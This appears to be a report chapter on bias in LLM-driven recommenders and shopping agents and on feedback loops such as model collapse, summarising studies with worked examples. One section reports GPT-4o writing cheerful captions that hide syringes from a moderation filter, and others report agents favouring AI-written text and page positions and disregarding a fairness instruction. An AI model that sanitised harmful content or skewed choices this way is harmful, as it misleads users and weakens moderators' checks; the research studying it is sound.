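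If the model gives a song's three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the song's probability is the product of the three, 0.18. Such a model learns mainly from the log of user behaviour, so it picks up the log's biases. It also picks up biases from text if the developer derives the tokens from written descriptions or starts from a model trained on web text.

In the third use, a chatbot recommends restaurants, or an agent reads a shop's page and buys something. The model often has no record of the user's past behaviour, so it relies on the wording of the request and on associations from its training. An item can then benefit from being famous on the web instead of popular on the platform. Behaviour logs still affect the recommendation, because the shop's page shows star ratings from self-selected customers, review counts and items in an order chosen by another system.

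### Captions that hide the problem

Herlihy and colleagues at Pinterest classified the harms that can arise behind the scenes. The least familiar is "sanitization", in which a model describes harmful material so cheerfully that the harm disappears from the description. They gave GPT-4o a picture of rubbish and used syringes. It mentioned the syringes when asked simply for a caption, but when the prompt also asked for a positive tone where possible, the caption began "Join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet". A moderation filter that checks only the caption would let the picture through, so an instruction meant to make the platform nicer can expose users to more harmful pictures.

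| Other harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Derogatory portrayal | GPT-4 Turbo expands "food for short men" into a search for diets that increase height |
| Erasure or a wrong assumption about identity | A search for bi pride outfits brings up gay pride shirts |
| Poor service | A search for make-up for darker skin returns results that ignore skin tone |
| Hallucination | A caption calls a toy safe for babies when nothing in the listing supports this |
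| Superfluous or insincere praise | A picture description credits "diverse skin tones" with adding vibrancy, while the description of another group of women doesn't mention skin |

(The toy is invented to show the kind of safety claim that worries the researchers.) The researchers collected these cases to illustrate the categories and didn't measure how often each harm occurs.

### Four biases in generated recommendations

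Han and colleagues derive four biases mathematically. Three of them come from attention, the calculation that sets how much each event in a user's history counts towards the next recommendation. The model gives every event a relevance score and converts the scores into weights:

weight of an event = e^(its score) / Σ over all events e^(score)

The weights add up to one, and modest differences in score become large ratios between weights. An event that scores 1 higher than another gets 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores 2 higher gets 7.4 times.

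*Position bias* arises because a transformer needs some signal of the order of events. A common method lowers the score of older ones:

score = relevance of the event's content − α × number of steps back

If four past purchases are equally relevant, each gets 25% of the weight when α = 0, but the latest gets 64% and the oldest 3% when α = 1. Han and colleagues prove that raising α never reduces the share of recent events. A high α suits someone whose needs have just changed, but it can let one afternoon's browsing outweigh a lasting interest. Han and colleagues advise platforms to set α separately in different places, such as a home feed and the results that follow a search. They consider some position bias unavoidable, since a model that ignored order couldn't detect a change in taste.

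*Popularity bias* begins in training, where each step raises the score of the token that came next in the log, so common tokens get more early increases than rare ones. Suppose comedies make up 60% of a history and documentaries 40%. If training leaves comedies with a score 1 higher, their share of the weight rises to 80%. Small matrix factorisation models similarly learn popularity first, but in a language model the exponential amplifies the bias. The bias can occur across a platform, where hits crowd out niche items, or within one person's history, where it narrows what they see. Han and colleagues' proof assumes that later training doesn't fully undo the early advantage, which they consider plausible but don't prove. They suggest reweighting the training data, limiting how sharply attention concentrates, or guaranteeing some exposure to rarer items. Each remedy can go too far and flatten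 real differences in taste.

*Latent driver bias* arises when the log doesn't record the reason for a choice, such as the user's mood or the fact that a purchase was a gift. These unrecorded reasons add random error to the scores, and the exponential can turn that error into large, unjustified differences in weight. If two past events are equally relevant on average and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, one event will get at least four times the weight of the other about a third of the time. The recommender then treats that event as the explanation for a choice whose real cause is missing from the log. Platforms can smooth the weights, try more varied items when they know little about a user, or collect more context, which also means collecting more personal data.

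*Synthetic data bias* arises when people let an agent choose for them and the platform trains the next model on those choices. Han and colleagues measure how concentrated the recommendations are by the chance that two independent recommendations are the same:

concentration = Σ over items (share of recommendations)²

In a mathematical model of repeated retraining, concentration provably rises, because each retrained agent reproduces the chance variation in a finite log and the next one adds more. The rise can be small. If two items are equally popular, concentration starts at 0.5. With 50 choices by users and 50 by the agent in each round, it settles at about 0.507. If the agent makes 90 of the 100 choices, it settles at about 0.525. Larger logs reduce the rise. The practical advice is to track concentration over time, because accuracy tests on old logs may not reveal it, and to keep enough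 of users' own choices in the data.

The results on position, popularity and latent drivers describe a single attention step, and other parts of a transformer could strengthen or weaken the effects. The result on synthetic data describes repeated retraining and doesn't involve attention. None of the four results uses data from a working platform, so the paper shows how these biases can arise but not how large they are in practice.

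### Names, dialects and job titles

Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, trained a conversational recommender based on BERT, an early language model, on Yelp reviews from seven North American cities. They gave it requests such as "Can you make a restaurant reservation for Alice?", changed only the name, and examined the top 20 results.

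Although the two sets of names were the same size, requests with names common among Black Americans produced 69.5% of the recommendations in the cheapest price category, and requests with names common among white Americans produced 30.5%. At the two highest price levels, requests with white Americans' names had the larger share overall, though few restaurants were in the top category and the pattern there varied between cities. Requests with white men's names produced more pubs and breweries, and those with women's names produced more desserts. Mentioning "my brother and his boyfriend" made recommendations of gay bars more likely, and mentioning a visit to a mosque led to cheaper suggestions than mentioning a visit to a synagogue.

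The name identified the person who needed a table and didn't indicate that they wanted a cheap one. Shen and colleagues didn't establish whether the association came from BERT's original training or from the reviews. Their model is also tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

More recent models respond to how people write. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave six models lists of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. They put 30 questions in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English, as in "Arre yaar, I'm dying of hunger. Kahan milta hai tasty food?" They repeated each question with 20 different lists.

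| Model | Extra Indian restaurants for Indian English | Extra Indian restaurants for Hindi-English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.78 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.09 | 2.54 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.08 | no significant difference |

The comparison is with Southern American English, and each list had 20 places. The larger of two OpenAI open-weight models showed no significant difference between dialects, but the smaller one recommended fewer Indian restaurants for Hindi-English than for American English. For products, Llama 3.1 70B suggested more sports, home, clothing and exercise items and fewer beauty and personal care items when the question mixed Hindi and English.

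This is a bias by the standard of equal treatment, since the questions had the same meaning. Whether it is one by the standard of stated preference depends on what people who write this way want. Someone who mixes Hindi into a request may be more likely than average to want Indian food, but may also be a tourist from Delhi looking for a burger. Venkateswaran and colleagues didn't ask any users what they wanted. They also generated the dialects with software and discarded answers that didn't contain exactly 20 names, which could have affected the comparison.

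New users pose a similar problem, because the system has only a few stated facts about them. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recommend fashion products for a 25-year-old trader, its list included a men's watch and a men's dress shirt. For a 30-year-old recruiter, it suggested handbags and women's shoes. Neither request stated the user's sex. Herlihy and colleagues also think that GPT-4o inferred political views when it recommended Ronald Reagan's autobiography to a 55-year-old male farmer from Oklahoma and Michelle Obama's to a 20-year-old woman from San Francisco. The evidence for this is weaker, since the farmer's list also included Jane Fonda's autobiography. Each example is a single answer, and another run could have produced a different one.

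### What shopping agents respond to

When an AI agent buys something for a user, the user doesn't choose from a list, so the agent's habits determine who makes the sale. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one for a typical person. They ran 500 trials for each of eight types of product, randomising the order, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

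If position didn't matter, each of eight identical products would have a 12.5% chance of being picked. The researchers' estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the second product in the top row 27% of the time and the one in the bottom left corner 3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third product in the top row, but less strongly. People also click more on items near the top, but the models favor different positions, so a seller can't rely on one position being best for every agent.

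The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent otherwise chose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The "Sponsored" label reduces a product's sales, but with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, an advert that moves the product from the bottom row to the top would still increase sales overall. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel out.

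The researchers assigned high positions and badges at random, so neither indicated quality. In a real shop they may, so responding to them isn't always a mistake. The agents also sometimes overlooked lower prices. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

Different agents also favoured different brands. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, compared with about 25% for the other two models, and some brands of stapler never sold. The products differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the brand name. Companies have since replaced all three models, and the biases can change with an update. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

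### A preference for AI-written descriptions

Agents' choices also depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the description. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write alternatives. The same or other models then chose between two descriptions of each item. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and asked a few people to make similar choices without telling them which descriptions a model had written.

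| Item described by GPT-4 | Models chose the AI-written version | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

Bias here is the gap between the two columns, with human judgement as the standard. People also preferred GPT-4's versions for papers and films, which suggests that some of its writing was better. The gap also depended on which model wrote the text. For films described by GPT-3.5, models chose the AI-written version 56% of the time and people chose it 57% of the time.

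The human tests had only 13 participants, all research assistants rather than shoppers. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, agree that larger human tests are necessary. They also accept that models may be responding to a style rather than to the writer's identity, but argue that a pleasing style is still poor evidence of a better product.

Experiments by Allouah and colleagues suggest that wording still mattered to somewhat newer models. An AI model rewrote one product's description after seeing its rivals' sales, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Since the rewrites were meant to persuade, these results don't show that an AI writing style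 alone increases sales.

Laurito and colleagues warn that a preference for AI-written text could force people to pay for an AI writing assistant to compete. Herlihy and colleagues note that search systems may also rank AI-written text higher, which would put sellers who don't use an assistant at a disadvantage before an agent compares any products.

### What the remedies fix

Shuffling the candidates gives every seller the same chance of a good position, but it does little for the buyer. Suppose an agent takes the first of two products 80% of the time regardless of quality, and otherwise picks the better one 90% of the time. With shuffling, the buyer gets the better product in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of cases. Asking the agent 25 times in random orders and taking the most frequent answer would raise this to about 79% if the answers were independent, but it takes 25 times the computation.

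Removing personal details helps treat users equally. It makes sense for a friend's name in a restaurant booking, which is irrelevant to what anyone wants to eat, but it makes recommendations worse when the detail is part of the request. Herlihy and colleagues had GPT-4o expand the search "outfits for women 50+" with instructions not to mention age, sex and other sensitive attributes. It produced "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style" and trends for professional settings, which could suit almost anyone. Without those instructions, it produced fashion tips and brands for women over 50. The researchers recommend studying search logs to learn which personal terms people add to improve their results, and passing those terms on to every later stage.

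Removal can also fail to produce equal treatment because other clues remain. GPT-4o apparently inferred the trader's sex from a job title and an employer, and a dialect affects the wording of the whole request. A system could first translate the request into standard English, but this might discard a real hint about what the user wants.

A fairness instruction promotes the standard it states only if the model follows it. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position, its effect didn't shrink substantially, even when the agents read a plain text list instead of a page. That test didn't involve social groups, but Wang and colleagues found that a general instruction to be unbiased made models overlook relevant differences, which gives little reason for optimism about instructions that do. According to Herlihy and colleagues, models also struggle to obey many prohibitions at once,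 and it is hard to predict which ones they will ignore.

Re-ranking changes the list after the model has produced it, so it can be used to pursue equal results for users or fair exposure for sellers even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Shen and colleagues suggest, for example, guaranteeing enough restaurants that don't serve alcohol. They didn't test this, and they expect strict quotas to make the recommendations less accurate. Re-ranking also helps little when an agent returns a single purchase, unless the platform can make the agent submit a shortlist first.

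None of these remedies gives the system information about what the user wants. Allouah and colleagues tried a simple way to add it, instructing agents to prioritise price as well as ignore position. The agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but they still favoured some positions on the page.

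## How outputs become the next training data

In a feedback loop, a system's output shapes the data that developers use to retrain it or train a later system. For example, when a shopping agent buys whatever is in the top left corner of a page, the shop logs the sale and trains its next recommender on it.

Outputs return as training data by three routes. Recommenders learn from clicks on items they recommended. People who post on a platform notice what its ranking promotes and post more of it. Generative models learn from web pages that earlier models wrote. One platform can have all three at once, but they need different remedies, because correcting a click log does not change what people post.

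### How a one-click lead grows

Suppose two songs appeal equally to an app's listeners, who click on either one 10% of the time. After 100 showings each, song A happens to have 11 clicks and song B has 10. The app retrains and from then on shows only the leader. Another 100 showings bring A about 10 more clicks, so the log now has about 21 for A and 10 for B, which looks like evidence that listeners prefer A. If the app had split those showings evenly, the count would have been about 16 to 15. After ten rounds of showing only A, the count is about 111 to 10.

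An engineer who divides clicks by showings will spot part of the error. After the first extra round, A has 21 clicks from 200 showings (10.5%) and B has 10 from 100 (10%). But A is still ahead, so the app keeps showing it and collects no more data on B. If B's true click rate were 15% and it had drawn only 10 clicks from its first 100 showings by chance, the engineer could never tell from the log.

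Other biases can reinforce themselves similarly. Chen and colleagues give the example of conformity. As users behave more like the majority, the log becomes more lopsided, which strengthens the pull towards the majority.

### What happens in simulations

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, built an artificial platform with 100 users and ten new items at every step. Each user had fixed tastes and chose one item per step, depending on its appeal and its place in the list. The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and with an ideal one that knew everybody's true tastes. They measured how alike two users' choices were by

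overlap = items that both users chose / items that either user chose

If two people each choose ten items and five are the same, their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should have some overlap, so the benchmark was the overlap under the ideal recommender.

When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they should have been, but the difference then faded. The excess similarity kept growing when the recommenders retrained at every step, and users got no more enjoyment from it. Users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally also become the most like their nearest neighbour.

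Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real film ratings by 6,040 people. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, each time adding some of the recommended films to the users' profiles. The recommended films became more popular on average, and the lists covered less of the catalogue. The arithmetic of one round is

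rise in the log's average popularity = K × θ / (D + K)

where D is the number of ratings in the log, K is the number that users add, and θ is how much more popular the recommended films are than the films already in the log. If 1,000 ratings are for films with an average popularity of 100, and users add 100 ratings for films averaging 150, the average rises by 100 × 50 / 1,100, or about 4.5. The next model then starts from the higher figure.

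Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, their profiles moved further from their original mix of genres than men's did, and towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. However, the simulated users accepted films according to rank alone, so a woman who hated war films was as likely to take one from the top of her list as a man who loved them. The result therefore describes people who choose films by their position in the list. Mansoury and colleagues note that the system's record of people's tastes drifted, not the tastes themselves.

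Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, gave their simulated users more independence. Starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories, they ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months with monthly retraining, and varied the share of choices made from the recommender's list between none and all. Earlier researchers had reported a paradox in which recommendations broaden what each person consumes but concentrate sales overall. These simulations also ended with heavier reliance on recommendations often going with more varied individual consumption, especially for music. But the same simulated users' consumption became less varied over time in every setting.

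The narrowing looked much the same however often users followed recommendations, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were either popular across the platform or favourites from their own past, which would itself narrow their choices. The theoretical analysis in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates the effect of users' changing interests from that of the recommender.

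The effect on sales depended on the recommender and the product. With the Amazon data, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient of sales across items from 0.71, when nobody followed its suggestions, to 0.95, when everybody always did. Another, which recommends items similar to past purchases, had a much smaller effect. Differences were mild for music, and the rise in concentration slowed over time in both datasets. The two-song example, where the leader takes everything, is therefore an extreme case.

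The definition of "alike" also matters. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the recommender considered most similar, so the pairs changed whenever it retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) reports that when users were paired by their true tastes instead, not every recommender made people more alike than the ideal one did. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this objection, and found too much overlap for every recommender except the random one.

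### How little comes from live systems

Most remedies for recommender bias have never been tested in a feedback loop. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested remedies on fixed data without updating the model. The three researchers also screened 347 papers for remedies tested through simulated retraining or on live users, and found 24.

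| How researchers tested the remedy | Studies | Studies that measured fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 14 | 8 |
| Live users only | 7 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

Two of the simulation-only studies aren't about recommenders. The live tests mostly measured performance, such as how often people clicked, which is understandable because 17 of the 24 studies have at least one author from industry. But a higher click rate doesn't show that a remedy made the system fairer to groups or items.

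Testing over several rounds matters because a remedy that works at first can fail later, as happened in one of the simulations in the review. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that a one-off correction leaves the feedback loop in place, which can bring the disparity back. They recommend judging fairness over a period instead of at each recommendation, which could also reduce engagement less.

Logs from real platforms offer some evidence that the loop exists outside simulations. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) found that personalised recommendations tended to narrow what shoppers on one platform clicked on, but less so what they bought. People may click on what a shop shows them but think harder before paying. If so, a recommender that learns mainly from clicks will overestimate how narrow its customers' interests are.

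### What people learn to post

Even a perfectly corrected log contains only the posts that people chose to write. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that debates about feeds focus on readers and overlook what people choose to post. A ranking gives some posts a large audience and others almost none, and people who post learn from the difference. Clementson therefore treats engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone, including people who read them in chronological order.

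If this is right, an experiment on readers can measure only part of a ranking's effect. On a hypothetical platform, 10% of posts are angry. The company introduces engagement ranking, and over a few years posters respond by making 20% of their posts angry. The ranking doubles the share of angry posts, from 20% of what people write to 40% of the feed. Researchers who move some readers to a chronological feed will see the share fall from 40% to 20% and report an effect of 20 percentage points. Without the ranking, angry posts would have filled only 10% of the feed, so the full effect is 30 points. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because both groups of readers draw on the same supply of posts. After switching feeds, people on X also still follow the accounts its ranking led them to, but those accounts affect only the people who follow them.

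Clementson uses the argument to explain how mixed findings on persuasion, such as the null results from Facebook and Instagram in 2020, can coexist with serious harm to the platform as a whole. The paper is a commentary, not an experiment, and its argument is awkward to test because no null result from readers can count against it, so the evidence has to come from people who post.

Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, report that social media users quickly learn that interesting, attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. In their research, giving people an incentive to share accurate posts reduced misinformation while keeping users engaged. This shows that posters respond to rewards, and Clementson's argument depends most on this step. It doesn't show how far any real ranking has changed what people write. To measure that, a platform would have to change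 the rewards for whole communities and compare what their members post, because a poster responds to an audience rather than to one reader.

The same loop affects professional producers. De Pasquale and colleagues write that creators move towards formats and topics known to draw high engagement, such as emotional or sensational ones. Chaney and colleagues note that Amazon and Netflix have used customers' consumption data to decide what to produce. Bias in those data can then influence which films are made, and re-ranking cannot recommend films that were never made.

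### Why rare cases vanish first

The third loop can run without ranking. A model writes text, people publish it, a crawler collects it, and a developer trains the next model on it. After several generations, the output can deteriorate, with rare material disappearing first. Researchers call this model collapse.

Suppose one story in a corpus of 1,000 has a deaf engineer as its hero. A model that learns the proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new stories, each with a 0.1% chance of featuring such a hero. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new stories has no examples from which to bring the character back. The table gives the approximate chance that a subject has disappeared after repeated rounds.

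| Stories about the subject in the original 1,000 | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

A common subject that loses a few stories by chance can regain them in the next round, but a subject that reaches zero stays there. Nothing in this example favours one hero over another, so subjects disappear through sampling alone.

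Real models add systematic errors, such as the preference for typical answers that human feedback can produce. If each generation raises the odds of every answer to the power 1.2, a group that appears in 10% of stories falls to 6.7% after one generation and 0.4% after five. According to *Data Feedback Loops*, how much a bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

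Both calculations assume that generated text replaces the original, but in practice a developer can add new text to old. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) cites work by Gerstgrasser and others which found that keeping enough human-made data prevents or limits collapse. In the first example, the deaf engineer stays in the corpus as long as the original 1,000 stories do. In the second, if human-written stories always make up half of the training set, the group's share of that set settles at about 7% instead of falling toward zero. The bias remains, though, and the group's share of the model's own stories settles at about 4.5%, less than half the original figure.

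### Minorities in repeated training

Rare groups in the data are exposed to this process in the same way as rare subjects. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of models on data including CelebA, a collection of face photos. Image generators learned from their predecessors' pictures, and classifiers from their predecessors' labels. When both processes ran on CelebA, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely. The researchers found that such chains can harm minorities even when the original dataset is unbiased.

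They also describe how a system that works badly for a group leads some of its members to stop using it, so the next dataset contains fewer of them and the next system may serve the rest even worse. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a similar spiral in recommenders, where users who get poor recommendations engage less.

Proskurina and colleagues looked for the same effect in text. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations, and had it write new ones. In one version it continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and in the other it imitated three examples. They then trained the model on its own biographies and repeated this for five rounds. After each round they had it pick the right occupation for real people from two options, and calculated an index of the gap between its success with men and with women. They also gave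 it a general knowledge test.

| Round | Gap index, continued biographies | Knowledge score | Gap index, imitated biographies | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The changes followed existing stereotypes. The model already recognised female nurses better than male nurses, and male professors better than female professors, and both gaps grew.

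Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness grows before a model's general abilities decline much. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the knowledge score barely moved. Later rounds fit the conclusion less well. With continued biographies, both measures worsened together. With imitated ones, the gap shrank almost to its starting point as the knowledge score fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-option test. The gap may have shrunk because a model that can no longer do the task has less room to do it unequally.

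Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, kept improving in the experiment while the gap grew. It was calculated on each round's own training data, and a model's own writing is easy for it to predict, so a developer who relied on perplexity would miss the problem. The gap also grew when each round began from a fresh model, so the generated text itself causes some of the growth. The experiment covered one small model, one language and one kind of bias.

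### Rankers that put AI-written text first

Generated text spreads faster if ranking systems favour it. *Source Echo Chamber* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) builds on recent findings that neural search models tend to rank AI-generated text above human-written text, which is known as source bias. Source bias resembles language models' preference for AI-written product descriptions.

In a recommender, source bias can connect the loops. *Source Echo Chamber* describes how AI-generated content enters the pool of candidate items, then users' histories, and finally the recommender's training data. If half of an app's articles are AI-written and its ranker gives them 60% of the places, readers with no preference will still give them 60% of their clicks. A model that counts clicks will then score AI-written articles higher, as it did with song A. Human writers lose readers each time the cycle repeats,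 although nobody has judged their articles to be worse.

### The price of exploration

The app in the two-song example can break its loop by reserving some showings for songs that its model wouldn't choose, which engineers call exploration. Say it gives B 10 of every 100 showings. If the songs are equally appealing, the app loses no clicks. If B's true click rate is 8%, the app loses 0.2 clicks per 100 showings, or 2% of the total. If B's true rate is 15%, B will get about 60 clicks from 400 extra showings, compared with about 40 at a rate of 10%. Chance rarely produces a difference that large, so the app can switch to B.

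Random showings lose more clicks in a real catalogue, where most items don't suit most people. If songs picked at random have a click rate of 1%, the same 10 showings produce 0.9 fewer clicks, a loss of 9% of the total. *Recommender Systems: A Primer* (2023) therefore describes bandit algorithms, which add a controlled amount of guided randomness instead of choosing purely at random. Developers can reduce the loss further by also training on ordinary logs, but this brings back the bias of the system that produced them.

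Stoecker and colleagues' review includes two live tests of exploration methods, one of them in advertising. Both measured performance but not fairness. Exploration is a sound way to learn what people like, but its effect on groups in live use is still largely inferred.

### Correcting, keeping and labelling data

Propensity weighting corrects for past exposure without making the service worse for users. Chaney and colleagues tried such weights in a preliminary test and found that, with repeated retraining, the weights could make users better off and less alike. The review by Stoecker and colleagues also lists a related method for a video recommender. The recommender's developers tested the method in simulation and on live users, and measured fairness as well as performance. But weighting can't help with songs that the app never shows, so it works best alongside some exploration.

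Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to log information about the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour, so that researchers can later separate the recommender's influence on clicks from users' own preferences. This takes little effort if a company does it from the start, but the information can't be fully reconstructed afterwards.

For generative models, the best-supported remedy is to keep human-made data in the training set. Text from before chatbots became common contains no recent events or slang, so developers have to keep finding new human writing. The older text also has its own stereotypes and gaps, and this remedy can at best keep them from growing.

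Wyllie and colleagues choose each training batch so that it represents combinations of groups and labels more evenly. In their simulations, this reduced the unfairness that repeated training caused. As with reweighting, the developer has to know who belongs to which group and choose the target proportions.

Labelling the origin of text and pictures would let developers tell human work from generated work. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Wyllie and colleagues cite research on language models which concludes that removing generated text from training data improves later performance. Labels help only if the companies that generate text apply them and they survive copying and editing. Without labels, developers have to rely on software that guesses, and its errors could affect some groups more than others. If a detector mistook the careful English of second-language writers for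 machine output, filtering would remove human text from a group that the corpus already under-represents, much as C4's word list did with African American English.
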